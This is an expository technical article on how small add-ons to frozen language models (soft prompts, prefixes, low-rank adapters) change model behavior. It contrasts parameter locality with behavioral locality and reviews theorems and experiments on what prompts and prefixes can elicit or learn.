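# Parameter Locality and Behavioral Locality in Models with Frozen Core Weights

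## Frozen weights, adapters and two kinds of locality

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed after the model is released. A developer who wants the model to keep learning from new documents or users' corrections can either retrain the weights or leave them unchanged and train a small addition around them, which takes less computation. In the second case, the unchanged weights are called a *frozen core* and the addition is called an *add-on*. An add-on confines the change to a small share of the model's numbers, often less than a thousandth, but this does not guarantee that the change in the model's behavior is also confined.

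### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*. A transformer processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, each vector has 12,288 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

Each layer first uses *attention* to move information between positions. For every token, it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the value vectors in those proportions. A *feed-forward* block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to every number in the result, such as ReLU, which replaces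 negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's *hidden units*. Attention and the feed-forward block each add their results to a running vector, the *residual stream*. Most of the weights are entries in the matrices used in these steps. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, count four matrices in the attention part of a layer (for queries, keys, values and output) and two in the feed-forward part.

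After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. A token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Whatever a change in the weights does to the model's behavior, it does by way of these probabilities.

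### Soft prompts, prefixes and low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, instead froze the weights and trained only a *soft prompt*, a few extra vectors placed in front of the input. These vectors occupy positions where word vectors would normally go, but they need not match any word. For a version of Google's T5 model with 11 billion weights, a five-vector prompt contains 20,480 numbers per task. With 100-vector prompts, the method matched full fine-tuning at that model size on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, but it lagged on smaller models.

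*Prefix tuning* puts trained vectors at every layer. Later tokens attend to them as though they were earlier words, and the prefix affects the rest of the text only through this attention. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained about 250,000 numbers, roughly 0.1% as many as the model had weights, to make a medium-sized GPT-2 turn data tables into sentences. On restaurant descriptions, the full prefix outperformed ten vectors at the input alone, scoring 69.7 rather than 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text.

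A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, adds the product of two smaller matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A reduces the input x to r numbers and B maps them back to the size of the layer's output, so the adapter can change that output in at most r independent directions. The number r is the adapter's *rank*. One of GPT-3's square attention matrices has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

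Some other add-ons train a few existing parameters or edit the residual stream directly, but most of the theory is about these three.

### Why a developer would freeze the core

Adapters were first used to save storage. With rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new GPT-3 task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up 35 terabytes. Apple (2024) built its on-device assistant this way, with adapters of tens of megabytes that the phone loads and swaps as the task changes. An adapter fits only the exact core on which it was trained, so app developers who made their own for Apple's model had to retrain them for every new version. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, support for adapters ends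 with OS 27.

An add-on is also easy to remove. Subtracting BA restores W, and Li and Liang point out that a service could delete a user by deleting that user's prefix. For models that learn during use, this is also a safety feature. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* ranks the ability to roll back an update among the properties that most affect how risky such a model would be. The same essay notes that continual learning largely does not exist yet in language models, so most evidence about add-ons comes from one adaptation, or a short series of them, made in a laboratory.

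Neural networks that train on a new task tend to lose old ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, and the losses can include safety behavior. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, stresses that a model's trained refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning would update. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety during fine-tuning as a case of catastrophic forgetting and found that methods against forgetting reduce that loss.

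A released model also accumulates evaluations and approvals that refer to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark report, the red-team review, the integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. If the weights change, somebody has to repeat that work.

Researchers disagree about whether to freeze the core weights completely. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, train nothing after release. Their agents instead store lessons as plain-language rules in an external memory. *Position* (2026), by contrast, argues for memory modules around a core that still receives slow, infrequent updates, because the core could then generalize from what the memory has accumulated.

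### The hope that tested behavior survives

Many people expect freezing the core to do more than save resources and make changes reversible. They reason that an unchanged core can still do whatever it could do before, and that the developer's tests of it remain valid. Lester and colleagues wrote that freezing "prevents the model from modifying its general understanding of language". Apple described its unchanged base parameters as "preserving the general knowledge of the model". Kishore (2026) wrote in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* that "the base model is frozen, so there is nothing to forget".

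*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a more guarded version of the argument. It calls updates "unbounded" when the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators examined, and is cautiously optimistic that audits before release may be enough for learning that stays text-based and sufficiently bounded. This argument depends on a bound on the model's drift, which a small add-on provides only if a small change to the weights also means a small change in behavior.

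Some evidence supports this hope. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on six other question-answering datasets. The soft prompt beat full fine-tuning on four of them, by 12.5 points on a set drawn from textbooks, and lost by less than two points on the other two. Li and Liang saw a similar advantage on unfamiliar topics and called the reason an open question. However, these tests measure how well the *new* skill transfers to other data. Checking whether tested behavior survives requires comparing the adapted model with the original on material unrelated to the training.

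Kishore's comparison of two add-ons suggests that freezing a model's core weights is not enough to preserve its behavior. Kishore trained both to correct factual and reasoning errors in Google's Gemma 4 E2B, whose core stayed frozen. A module that adds corrections to the logits left the model's score on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unchanged at 125. A LoRA lowered it to 64, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The LoRA also fixed more of the errors, with 50 correct answers out of 60 against the module's 32. Because the core was frozen in both cases, freezing cannot explain why only the module preserved the MMLU score. The reason is hard to tell, because the module differed from the LoRA in place and size, and Kishore describes a penalty for straying from the original probabilities only for the module.

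Freezing weights does not guarantee unchanged behavior. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) observes that a frozen part of a network can produce different outputs when a change upstream gives it different inputs. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) edit the residual stream of a frozen model. They say this avoids forgetting in the weights, but that tasks which share an add-on can still interfere inside it. Liu and colleagues' method keeps the released file recoverable bit for bit, but they explicitly do not claim that the file's validation transfers to the updated model.

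### Parameter locality

People mean two things when they call an update "small" or "contained". The first is *parameter locality*, which means that the trained change is confined in the weights. Engineers measure this by the number of trained parameters or by the change's rank, size or location, and these measures can disagree sharply.

Number can mean how many weights change or how many numbers training adjusts, and these counts can differ. A rank-1 adapter on a GPT-3 attention matrix W has 24,576 trainable numbers, but adding the adapter's product BA to W may change practically all of W's 151 million entries. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can move a layer's output, and it can be high even when few weights change. Adding a small amount to each diagonal entry of W changes fewer than one entry in ten thousand, but the change has the full rank of 12,288.

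The size of an update is the distance that the weights move, usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Liu and colleagues limit how far each weight can move. Their model stores each weight as a rounded 4-bit code, and training may move the weight only within the interval that rounds to the same code.

Place is the position of the change in the network, from the input to the last layer. One of Kishore's side experiments hints at why it matters. Training a 1.6-million-parameter module at the seventh of 35 layers on preferred and rejected answers left the model with 13% on MMLU, while the 34-million-parameter module at the output did no measurable harm. But the 13% comes from a single run on 30 questions, and the logs no longer exist.

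### Behavioral locality

*Behavioral locality* is about outputs. Write p(·|x) for the original model's probability distribution over outputs when the input is x, and q(·|x) for the updated model's. Let S be the *scope*, the set of inputs on which the developer wants the behavior to change. The update is behaviorally local, with tolerance ε, if

KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)) ≤ ε for every input x outside S.

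The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|x)/q(y|x)], summed over the possible outputs y. It is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal, so ε = 0 requires identical behavior outside the scope.

Hossen and colleagues show that, for any rule that scores answers between 0 and 1 (such as right or wrong, harmful or harmless), the expected score on an input can change by at most √(KL/2). A tolerance ε of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, and a tolerance of 0.0002 at most one point. The divergence here is measured over complete answers, so it is the sum of the divergences expected at each successive token. An average of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.02 over 200 tokens.

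The word "every" makes the definition strict. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) uses *functional drift*, an average of the output change over the old data, and benchmark scores are also averages. An update that left the answers to a million test prompts unchanged but reversed the answer to one other prompt outside the scope would fail the definition, yet it would barely change an average. Even equal scores do not show that every answer stayed the same. Kishore's 125 correct answers before and after may not have been to the same questions.

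### Why neither implies the other

An output stage can have a *bias* for each token, a constant that the model adds to the token's logit regardless of the input. Raising one of these biases by 3 multiplies that token's exp(z) term in the softmax formula by e³, about 20, and leaves every other token's term unchanged. The token's odds, p/(1 − p), therefore rise by a factor of about 20 on every input. A probability of 1% becomes about 17%, and 50% becomes about 95%.

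In the weights, this is about as local as a change can be. It alters one number in a known place, has rank one, and is tiny beside the combined size of billions of weights. But it affects the model's behavior on every input, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Where the token started at 1%, the divergence for that one prediction is about 0.145, seven times the tolerance of 0.02. The effect is smaller where the token was never plausible. Odds of one in a million rise to one in fifty thousand, for a divergence of about 0.00002, which may well be within a nonzero tolerance. With ε at zero, every input exceeds the tolerance.

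Real add-ons contain trainable biases. Kishore's module has one for each of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Training biases inside the network can also be effective. Hu and colleagues cite results for RoBERTa, an older language model, in which training only the biases, about 0.1 million of 125 million parameters, gave an average score of 85.2 on eight language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

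Conversely, a large change to the parameters can leave behavior unchanged. For example, reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward block means permuting the rows of the first matrix (with their biases) and the columns of the second to match. The output stays the same because each unit still receives the same input and makes the same contribution to the sum. In a model of GPT-3's dimensions, with 49,152 hidden units per block, this moves about 1.2 billion parameters in a single layer, and the change generally has full rank.

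The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to how much behavior changes. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so an engineer can multiply the first matrix and its biases by c and divide the second matrix by c without changing the function. With one hidden unit, weights 2 and 3, and an input of 5, the output is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30; with weights 20 and 0.3 it is still 30. Because c can be arbitrarily large, the weights can move any distance while every output stays the same, apart from rounding error. Both alterations are behaviorally local with ε = 0 and an empty scope, but they fail every test of parameter locality except place.

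So a developer cannot tell how widely an update affects the model's behavior from the number of weights it changed, and a large change in the weights does not imply that the model behaves differently. But the developer can design the add-on, so the question is which limits on the add-on also limit the model's outputs.

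## What a learned prefix can change in a frozen attention layer

A prefix acts on a frozen model only through attention. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives exactly what a prefix can change in a single attention layer. The result also covers soft prompts and written prompts. A written prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors belong to real words. A prefix can reproduce any soft prompt by holding, at each layer, the vectors that the model would have computed there, but a soft prompt cannot reproduce every prefix.

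In practice, this additional freedom lets a soft vector produce more continuations than a token can. Petrov and colleagues started LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model, from each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812, and their search was not exhaustive.

### The output with one prefix vector

An attention layer usually contains several *heads*, which are copies of the attention step with their own query, key and value matrices. Consider one head and one position in the text. If eⱼ is the match score between this position's query and the key of visible token j, the shares of attention are

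Aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(eⱼ),

and the head's output is

t = Σⱼ Aⱼ Wᵥxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j and Wᵥ is the frozen value matrix.

Now place one trained vector s in front of the text. The frozen matrices give it a key and a value, like any other token, and its key gets some score eₛ. The scores of the content tokens (the real text) stay the same, because each depends only on two unchanged vectors and on frozen matrices. Only the denominator grows, from Z to Z + exp(eₛ). The prefix therefore draws the share

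a = exp(eₛ) / (Z + exp(eₛ)),

and content token j keeps

exp(eⱼ) / (Z + exp(eₛ)) = (1 − a)Aⱼ.

Every content token loses the same proportion of its attention. Adding up the value vectors with the new shares gives the new output:

t′ = (1 − a)t + a·Wᵥs.

So the prefix moves the old output a fraction a of the way toward a fixed point, Wᵥs. The text determines a but does not affect Wᵥs.

A case with three content tokens and two-dimensional value vectors shows the arithmetic.

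| | exp(score) | Share without prefix | Share with prefix | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (4, 0) |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0, 10) |
| Token 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0, 5) |
| Prefix | 10 | – | 0.50 | (10, 0) |

Without the prefix, the output is 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (2, 4). With it, the prefix gets a = 10/20 = 0.5 of the attention, and the output is (6, 2), halfway between (2, 4) and the prefix's value vector, (10, 0). Token 1 gets five thirds as much attention as token 2 in both cases. Training could produce a prefix that gets 99% of the attention, or one with a different value vector, but token 1 would still get more attention than token 2. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices isn't restricted in this way and could give token 3 the largest share.

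*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described prefix tuning as a gated change to each head's output, but Petrov and colleagues used the formula to study what a prefix can and cannot learn. They also tested the formula on LLaMA, with a one-vector prefix at the first layer and a test sequence that restates a table as a sentence. In the head they plotted, attention over the real tokens had the same relative distribution with and without the prefix, and the head's outputs matched the formula's predictions.

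The formula limits the form of the change but not which inputs it affects. Because a softmax share is never exactly zero, the prefix shifts this head's output on every input except where t already equals Wᵥs. The shift can be tiny where the prefix's key matches the query poorly, but nothing in the frozen weights guarantees a poor match on the inputs the developer wants to leave alone.

A variant called LLaMA-Adapter applies softmax to the prefix and the content separately, then multiplies the prefix part by a gate g and adds it to the content part. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, the content tokens then keep exactly the attention weights they had without the prefix. But the prefix's attention weights always sum to g, so a poor match with the query no longer reduces the prefix's total weight.

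### Longer prefixes

With n prefix vectors s₁ to sₙ, which draw the shares a₁ to aₙ, the same steps give

t′ = (1 − Σₖ aₖ)t + Σₖ aₖ Wᵥsₖ.

The content tokens still keep their proportions, but the prefix now contributes a mixture of n value vectors, in proportions that can differ from one query to the next. Its contribution can therefore lie anywhere in a space of up to n dimensions. Each head outputs fewer numbers than the whole layer, so a moderately long prefix can cover all of the head's directions. In a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads, each head outputs 128 numbers, and 128 prefix vectors are enough for what *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* calls a full-rank update to the head.

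Trained prefixes seem to use much less of this space. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on GPT-2 to classify emotions in text. In the first layer, each prefix position drew nearly the same share of the prefix's attention whatever the input was, so the ten vectors acted almost like one. The third layer made more use of them, with large variation at three positions. The researchers guess that two requirements on each vector conflict, since it must attract attention through the key matrix and set a direction through the value matrix.

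### Eliciting a skill and learning a new one

Prefix tuning often performs as well as full fine-tuning, which is puzzling if a prefix cannot rearrange attention within a layer. To explain this, Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that prefixes are good at *eliciting* skills and bad at teaching *new* ones. Eliciting a skill means getting the model to use a computation that its frozen weights already perform, while a new skill requires a computation that they do not perform. For example, after the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie", a language model could plausibly continue the review, label its sentiment or translate it into French. A prefix that makes the model always translate elicits a skill that the frozen weights already provide.

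They tested this on small transformers that they trained from scratch, so that they knew which skills each model had. In one experiment, a model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits, each between 0 and 7, into ascending order, and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85%, while a one-vector prefix reached 0% in all ten runs.

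The attention patterns fit the theory. To produce the first digit of its answer, the original model attended mostly to the smallest digits in the input. After full fine-tuning, it attended to the largest digits first. With the prefix, it still attended to the zeros. This experiment does not prove that no prefix could work. The old output t contains some information about every digit, and the formula does not rule out that later steps could use it.

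The prefix was too weak to teach the model the new task, but it still disrupted a skill the model already had. With the prefix attached, accuracy on sorting in ascending order was also 0%, and the paper's example is not sorted in either direction. Removing the prefix restores the skill.

To test elicitation, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, four-head model to sort up, sort down, add one to each digit and add two. Each task made up a quarter of the training data, and nothing in the input indicated which one was wanted, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. One-vector prefixes steered it to a chosen task with accuracies of 95% for sorting up, 90% for sorting down, 95% for adding one and 98% for adding two.

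Unlike the first model, this one already had the attention patterns it needed. One head attended first to small digits, another attended first to large ones, and two attended to the digits in order. The researchers think the attention layer prepares all four answers in parallel and the feed-forward block picks one. The prefix's constant push would then determine which one it picks. As evidence, they plotted two numbers from the residual stream for ten input sequences. Without a prefix, the points had no visible relation to the task the model went on to perform, but with prefixes they formed one cluster per task.

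Such a selector can greatly change a model's behavior. Each prefix raised one task to at least 90% and reduced the other three from about 25% to 1% or less, whatever digits the user entered. Knowing that a model is limited in learning new skills therefore does little to help predict which of its existing skills it will use.

The researchers' largest model had 40 layers with four heads each, and they trained it on the same four tasks. They then used prefixes of 12 vectors to teach it two new tasks. One was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each, which combines two skills from training. The prefix reached 93%. The other was the *double histogram*, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The prefix for this task reached 1%, averaged over three runs. The double histogram is easy enough that a transformer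 with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly, but it requires finding matching digits and counting them, which none of the four training tasks requires.

To test whether the prefix failed only because it had too few trainable parameters, Petrov and colleagues trained a 4-layer model on the same four tasks and compared a 12-vector prefix with a rank-1 LoRA that had the same number. The LoRA reached 92% on the double histogram and the prefix reached 0%.

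This comparison rules out parameter count as the explanation. The LoRA was attached only to the feed-forward blocks and left every query, key and value matrix frozen, so, like the prefix, it could change attention only indirectly, by changing what later layers received. The inability to rearrange attention within a layer can therefore hardly be the whole reason the prefix failed. The two add-ons also respond differently to their input. A rank-1 adapter pushes a matrix's output along one direction by an amount that can be positive or negative and has no upper limit, whereas a prefix vector's share of attention lies between 0 and 1 and can grow only if the other shares shrink. The experiment does not show which difference was decisive.

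### How a prefix changes attention in later layers

The derivation assumes that the content vectors entering the layer are the same with and without the prefix. This is true at the first attention layer if adding the prefix does not change how the model encodes the positions of the content tokens. It is generally false at later layers, because the prefix changes the first layer's output, and the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from that output.

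Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers joined directly, without the feed-forward block and other parts that normally come between them. Write μ for Wᵥs, and aᵢ for the share that the prefix draws at position i of the first layer. That layer now outputs (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢμ at position i. The second layer originally scored the match between positions i and j as tᵢ·Htⱼ, where H combines its frozen query and key matrices and a constant scale factor. With the changed vectors, the score becomes

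(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢ·Htⱼ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) μ·Htⱼ + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ) tᵢ·Hμ + aᵢaⱼ μ·Hμ.

Through these extra terms, a prefix at the first layer can change which token the second layer attends to most, which it could not do in its own layer. Suppose the prefix draws half of the attention at every position, so that all the products of shares equal 0.25. The last two terms are then the same for every token j, and softmax cancels them. Let a query's original scores be 2 for token A and 1 for token B, which gives A 73% of the attention and B 27%. If μ·Htⱼ is 0 for A and 4 for B, the new scores are 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 for A and 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 for B, so A gets 32% and B gets 68%.

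Some restriction remains even here. Because μ·Htⱼ involves only token j, B's match score in this example rises by the same amount for every query. Full fine-tuning can replace H and so raise B's score for one query while lowering it for another. For deeper networks, Petrov and colleagues argue more informally that learning through a prefix is probably inefficient, because a prefix vector interacts with each token only through a single number, the match score, and everything that combines information from different tokens is frozen. However, the rank-1 adapter that learned the double histogram was under much the same constraints.

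So the result for one layer is a theorem, while the claim about deep networks rests on an argument and on experiments with small models. Petrov and colleagues changed their wording to reflect this. In the first version, they wrote that prefix tuning is "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and cannot learn new tasks that require new attention patterns. In the version published at ICLR 2024, they wrote "potentially less expressive" and that these methods "may not be able to" learn such tasks. They left open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models and whether their conclusions hold for soft prompts placed after the input.

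### Evidence from larger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the limit for shallow transformers but deny that it explains how prefixes behave in large ones. They trained prefixes on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and plotted attention in the final layer, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. Attention over the real tokens had changed considerably. The plots cover only one example from each of two datasets, but the finding is easy to believe because Petrov and colleagues' own formula predicts such changes in later layers.

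Wang and colleagues' other measurement tests more directly whether small add-ons affect only the task they were trained on. They trained add-ons for Qwen2.5-3B on Reddit comments labeled by emotion, then ran the models on TruthfulQA, an unrelated set of questions. They compared the vectors at layer 18 with those of the original model, using a similarity index that equals 1 when the two sets match. The LoRA model scored 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. The prefixes therefore disturbed the model's processing of unrelated text far more than the LoRA did, although a prefix is supposed to be the more limited add-on. The model's answers could in principle stay the same even when these vectors change.

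Wang and colleagues blame the poor performance of prefixes on competition for attention inside softmax. In the three-token example, the prefix drew half the attention. With 3,000 tokens of similar scores, it would draw about 0.1%. A prefix strong enough to matter in a long text may therefore take most of the attention in a short one. Their alternative takes the trained part out of softmax and adds φ(q)M to the head's output, where q is the query, φ a fixed function and M a trained matrix. It beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 points across six test settings. That is consistent with their explanation, but M also makes the added term more flexible, which might account for part of the gain.

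Newer results are more favorable to prefixes. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with worked solutions to reasoning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the prefix reached 41.92% and outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A prefix on LLaMA-2 also matched or beat LoRA on two sets of mathematics problems. On the harder AIME competition problems, the Qwen prefix stayed at the original model's level of about 13%, while the methods that change weights fell to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that AIME scores did not improve because their training data excluded long solutions.

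They also proved that a prefix can sometimes do what a LoRA cannot. Their theorem concerns one attention layer and one fixed text, and it counts how many new directions an add-on can contribute to the value vectors, beyond those that the original model produces for that text. A LoRA on the value matrix acts on the tokens' own vectors, so it can add no more directions than its rank r, and no more than the number of independent directions among those vectors. A prefix brings its own value vectors, so with m of them it can add up to m directions. (Both are also subject to the number of unused directions that remain.)

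Suppose that every token's vector is a multiple of one vector, and that the layer should send tokens of two classes to two perpendicular outputs. No LoRA of any rank can do this, because a matrix maps points on a line to points on a line. Two prefix vectors can do it if each has a key that tokens of one class attend to and a value equal to the desired output for that class.

This is all consistent with Petrov and colleagues. A prefix cannot reorder attention among the content tokens of its own layer, but it can add output directions that the content does not supply. Whether it is weaker or stronger than a LoRA depends on whether the task needs reordered attention or new output directions. The GPQA result does not show that a prefix taught the Qwen model a new skill, because the model could already reason to some extent and the prefix may have made it use that ability more reliably. Determining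 which happened would require knowing what the model had learned beforehand, as Petrov and colleagues did with their sorting models.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar distinction by analyzing the training objective rather than the network's internals. Suppose the training text comes from many tasks, where task τ occurs with probability P(τ) and produces text x with probability P(x|τ). The predictor with the lowest expected loss is then Bayesian. It keeps a probability for each task, updates these probabilities as it processes the text, and uses them to weight the average of the tasks' predictions. A network that is flexible enough and has trained long enough comes close to this predictor.

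For such a predictor, a prompt s is simply additional evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each task after the prompt is

P(τ|s) ∝ P(s|τ) P(τ).

A prompt can make a rare task nearly certain, but if a task had probability zero in training, its posterior probability is zero for every prompt. This is the Bayesian counterpart of the difference between eliciting and learning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a long enough prompt can make the predictor essentially optimal for any single task that has support in the training distribution. They add that prompting may fail when a task, such as the double histogram, requires behavior unlike anything in the training mixture. It may also fail when the target is itself a mixture of several tasks, even if the predictor knows each of them.

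As an example of the second case, suppose the predictor was trained on flip sequences from many coins, each with a probability of heads drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the developer wants predictions for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips gives a prediction of 21/102, or about 0.206. A longer prompt with the same proportion of heads brings the prediction closer to 0.2.

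Now suppose the developer wants a predictor for a sequence that comes from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, each equally likely. The ideal predictor assigns probability only to these two coins. After five heads and five tails it gives them equal probability, and one more head makes the 80% coin four times as likely as the other, so its prediction for heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The original predictor, after the same 11 flips, gives 7/13, or about 0.54. No prompt made of flips can make the original predictor match the ideal one. Evidence of k heads in n flips multiplies the even starting distribution by θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where θ is the coin's probability of heads, and this function has a single peak, while the target distribution has two.

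Genewein and colleagues tested both targets on a transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. They trained the networks on 100-flip sequences from random coins, tuned them on 50-flip sequences from the target and tested them on sequences of up to 200 flips. They mainly measured *regret*, which is how much a network's prediction loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true coin. They repeated each tuning run ten times.

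For the single 20% coin, a soft prompt of six vectors brought both networks to the optimum, but the best prompt of six actual flips, found by trying them all, did not. This is expected from the formula, since six flips with one head give a prediction of 0.25. The soft vectors do not correspond to any flips and put the network into internal states that no six flips produce.

For the two-coin mixture, the soft prompt improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, and neither did any other prompt or prefix tested. A soft prompt of 25 vectors also failed, so the short length does not explain the failure. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and a rank-4 LoRA reached it in the transformer. The Bayesian argument applies only to prompts made of real tokens, so the evidence that soft prompts fail on the same target is experimental and comes from two small networks.

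The limit also depends on what the model saw in training. If the training data had come from only two coins, with chances of heads of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely, and the predictor would remain a mixture of the two. A companion study, *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), found that the best prompts for such predictors are often unintuitive and make more sense once one knows the training distribution. Examples of the target task, the usual choice for a prompt, can be clearly worse than the best prompt.

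The two accounts disagree in places. Petrov and colleagues' 40-layer model was not trained on sorting combined with adding one. An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the four training tasks would give the combination zero probability, yet a prefix brought the model to 93%. Either the network had learned something more general than four separate tasks, or the prefix put it into states that the Bayesian account does not cover. Genewein and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They note that it is hard to say which tasks are truly new to a large commercial model, since its training distribution is known only implicitly, and that the limits of soft prompts outside the theory are unclear. Those limits must depend on the frozen weights, because Petrov and colleagues later showed that some transformers can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function given only a suitable prefix.

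## When a prompt can make a frozen transformer compute any function

In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein got image classifiers trained to label photographs to recognize handwritten digits without changing any weights. They trained a single border of pixels to put around every small picture of a digit, and assigned ten of the classifiers' old labels to the ten digits. They called this *adversarial reprogramming*.

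A soft prompt has a similar effect on a language model, and theorists have since studied which functions a prompt can make a frozen model compute. A frozen model with an adjustable prompt is a *universal approximator* for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every permitted error, some prompt brings the model's output within that error of the function. Theorists have proved several theorems establishing this property, under very different assumptions about the frozen weights and the prompt.

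### A frozen model that contains every table

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved an early theorem of this kind in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023). It covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and are *Lipschitz*, meaning the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For any L and any permitted error ε, a single transformer with a single prompt length works for all of these functions, and only the content of the prompt changes from function to function. The error is an average over inputs, so it can exceed ε on some of them.

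The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid. For example, suppose a function takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another, and both are rounded to one of ten values. The rounded function is then a table with ten entries, and there are 10¹⁰ such tables. Ten rounded numbers in the prompt can specify any one of them. The frozen transformer holds the right answer for every combination of table and input, so the prompt only selects a table that is already there.

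These tables quickly become enormous. For a sequence of three vectors with two numbers each, there are a million possible inputs, each with six output numbers, so the prompt must contain at least six million numbers. A constant function needs as long a prompt as a very irregular one. The frozen model's accuracy is also fixed, because a smaller ε requires a finer grid and therefore a deeper transformer.

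### One attention head as an interpolator

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) avoids these tables. It shows that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of vectors of length 1 in a space of m + 1 dimensions. The head's weights depend on neither the function nor the permitted error.

The prefix stores the function's values at N points p₁ to p_N, spread over the hypersphere. For an input x, the head returns

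Σₖ exp(λ x·pₖ) f(pₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ x·pₖ).

On a hypersphere, a larger dot product x·pₖ means a smaller distance, so the stored points nearest to x get the most attention. The number λ sets how sharply attention concentrates on them. Adding points and raising λ together reduces the error. Since λ is a factor in the prefix vectors, a more accurate prefix has more and larger vectors.

Petrov and colleagues make an ordinary head do this by dividing its vectors into three blocks, one for the input, one for the stored point and one for the stored value. The frozen matrices compare the text token's first block with the second block of each prefix vector, and output the third block of the prefix vectors. They also give the text tokens extremely low match scores with one another, so these tokens attend only to the prefix. This is compatible with the limit on what a prefix can change in a single layer,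 because the prefix does not rearrange attention among the text tokens.

The proof bounds the prefix length for m of at least 8, and the bound grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). When m is 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. With trained weights, the number of parameters typically grows as ε⁻ᵐ, so halving the error for the same m multiplies it by 256. Petrov and colleagues left open whether a much shorter prefix would be enough.

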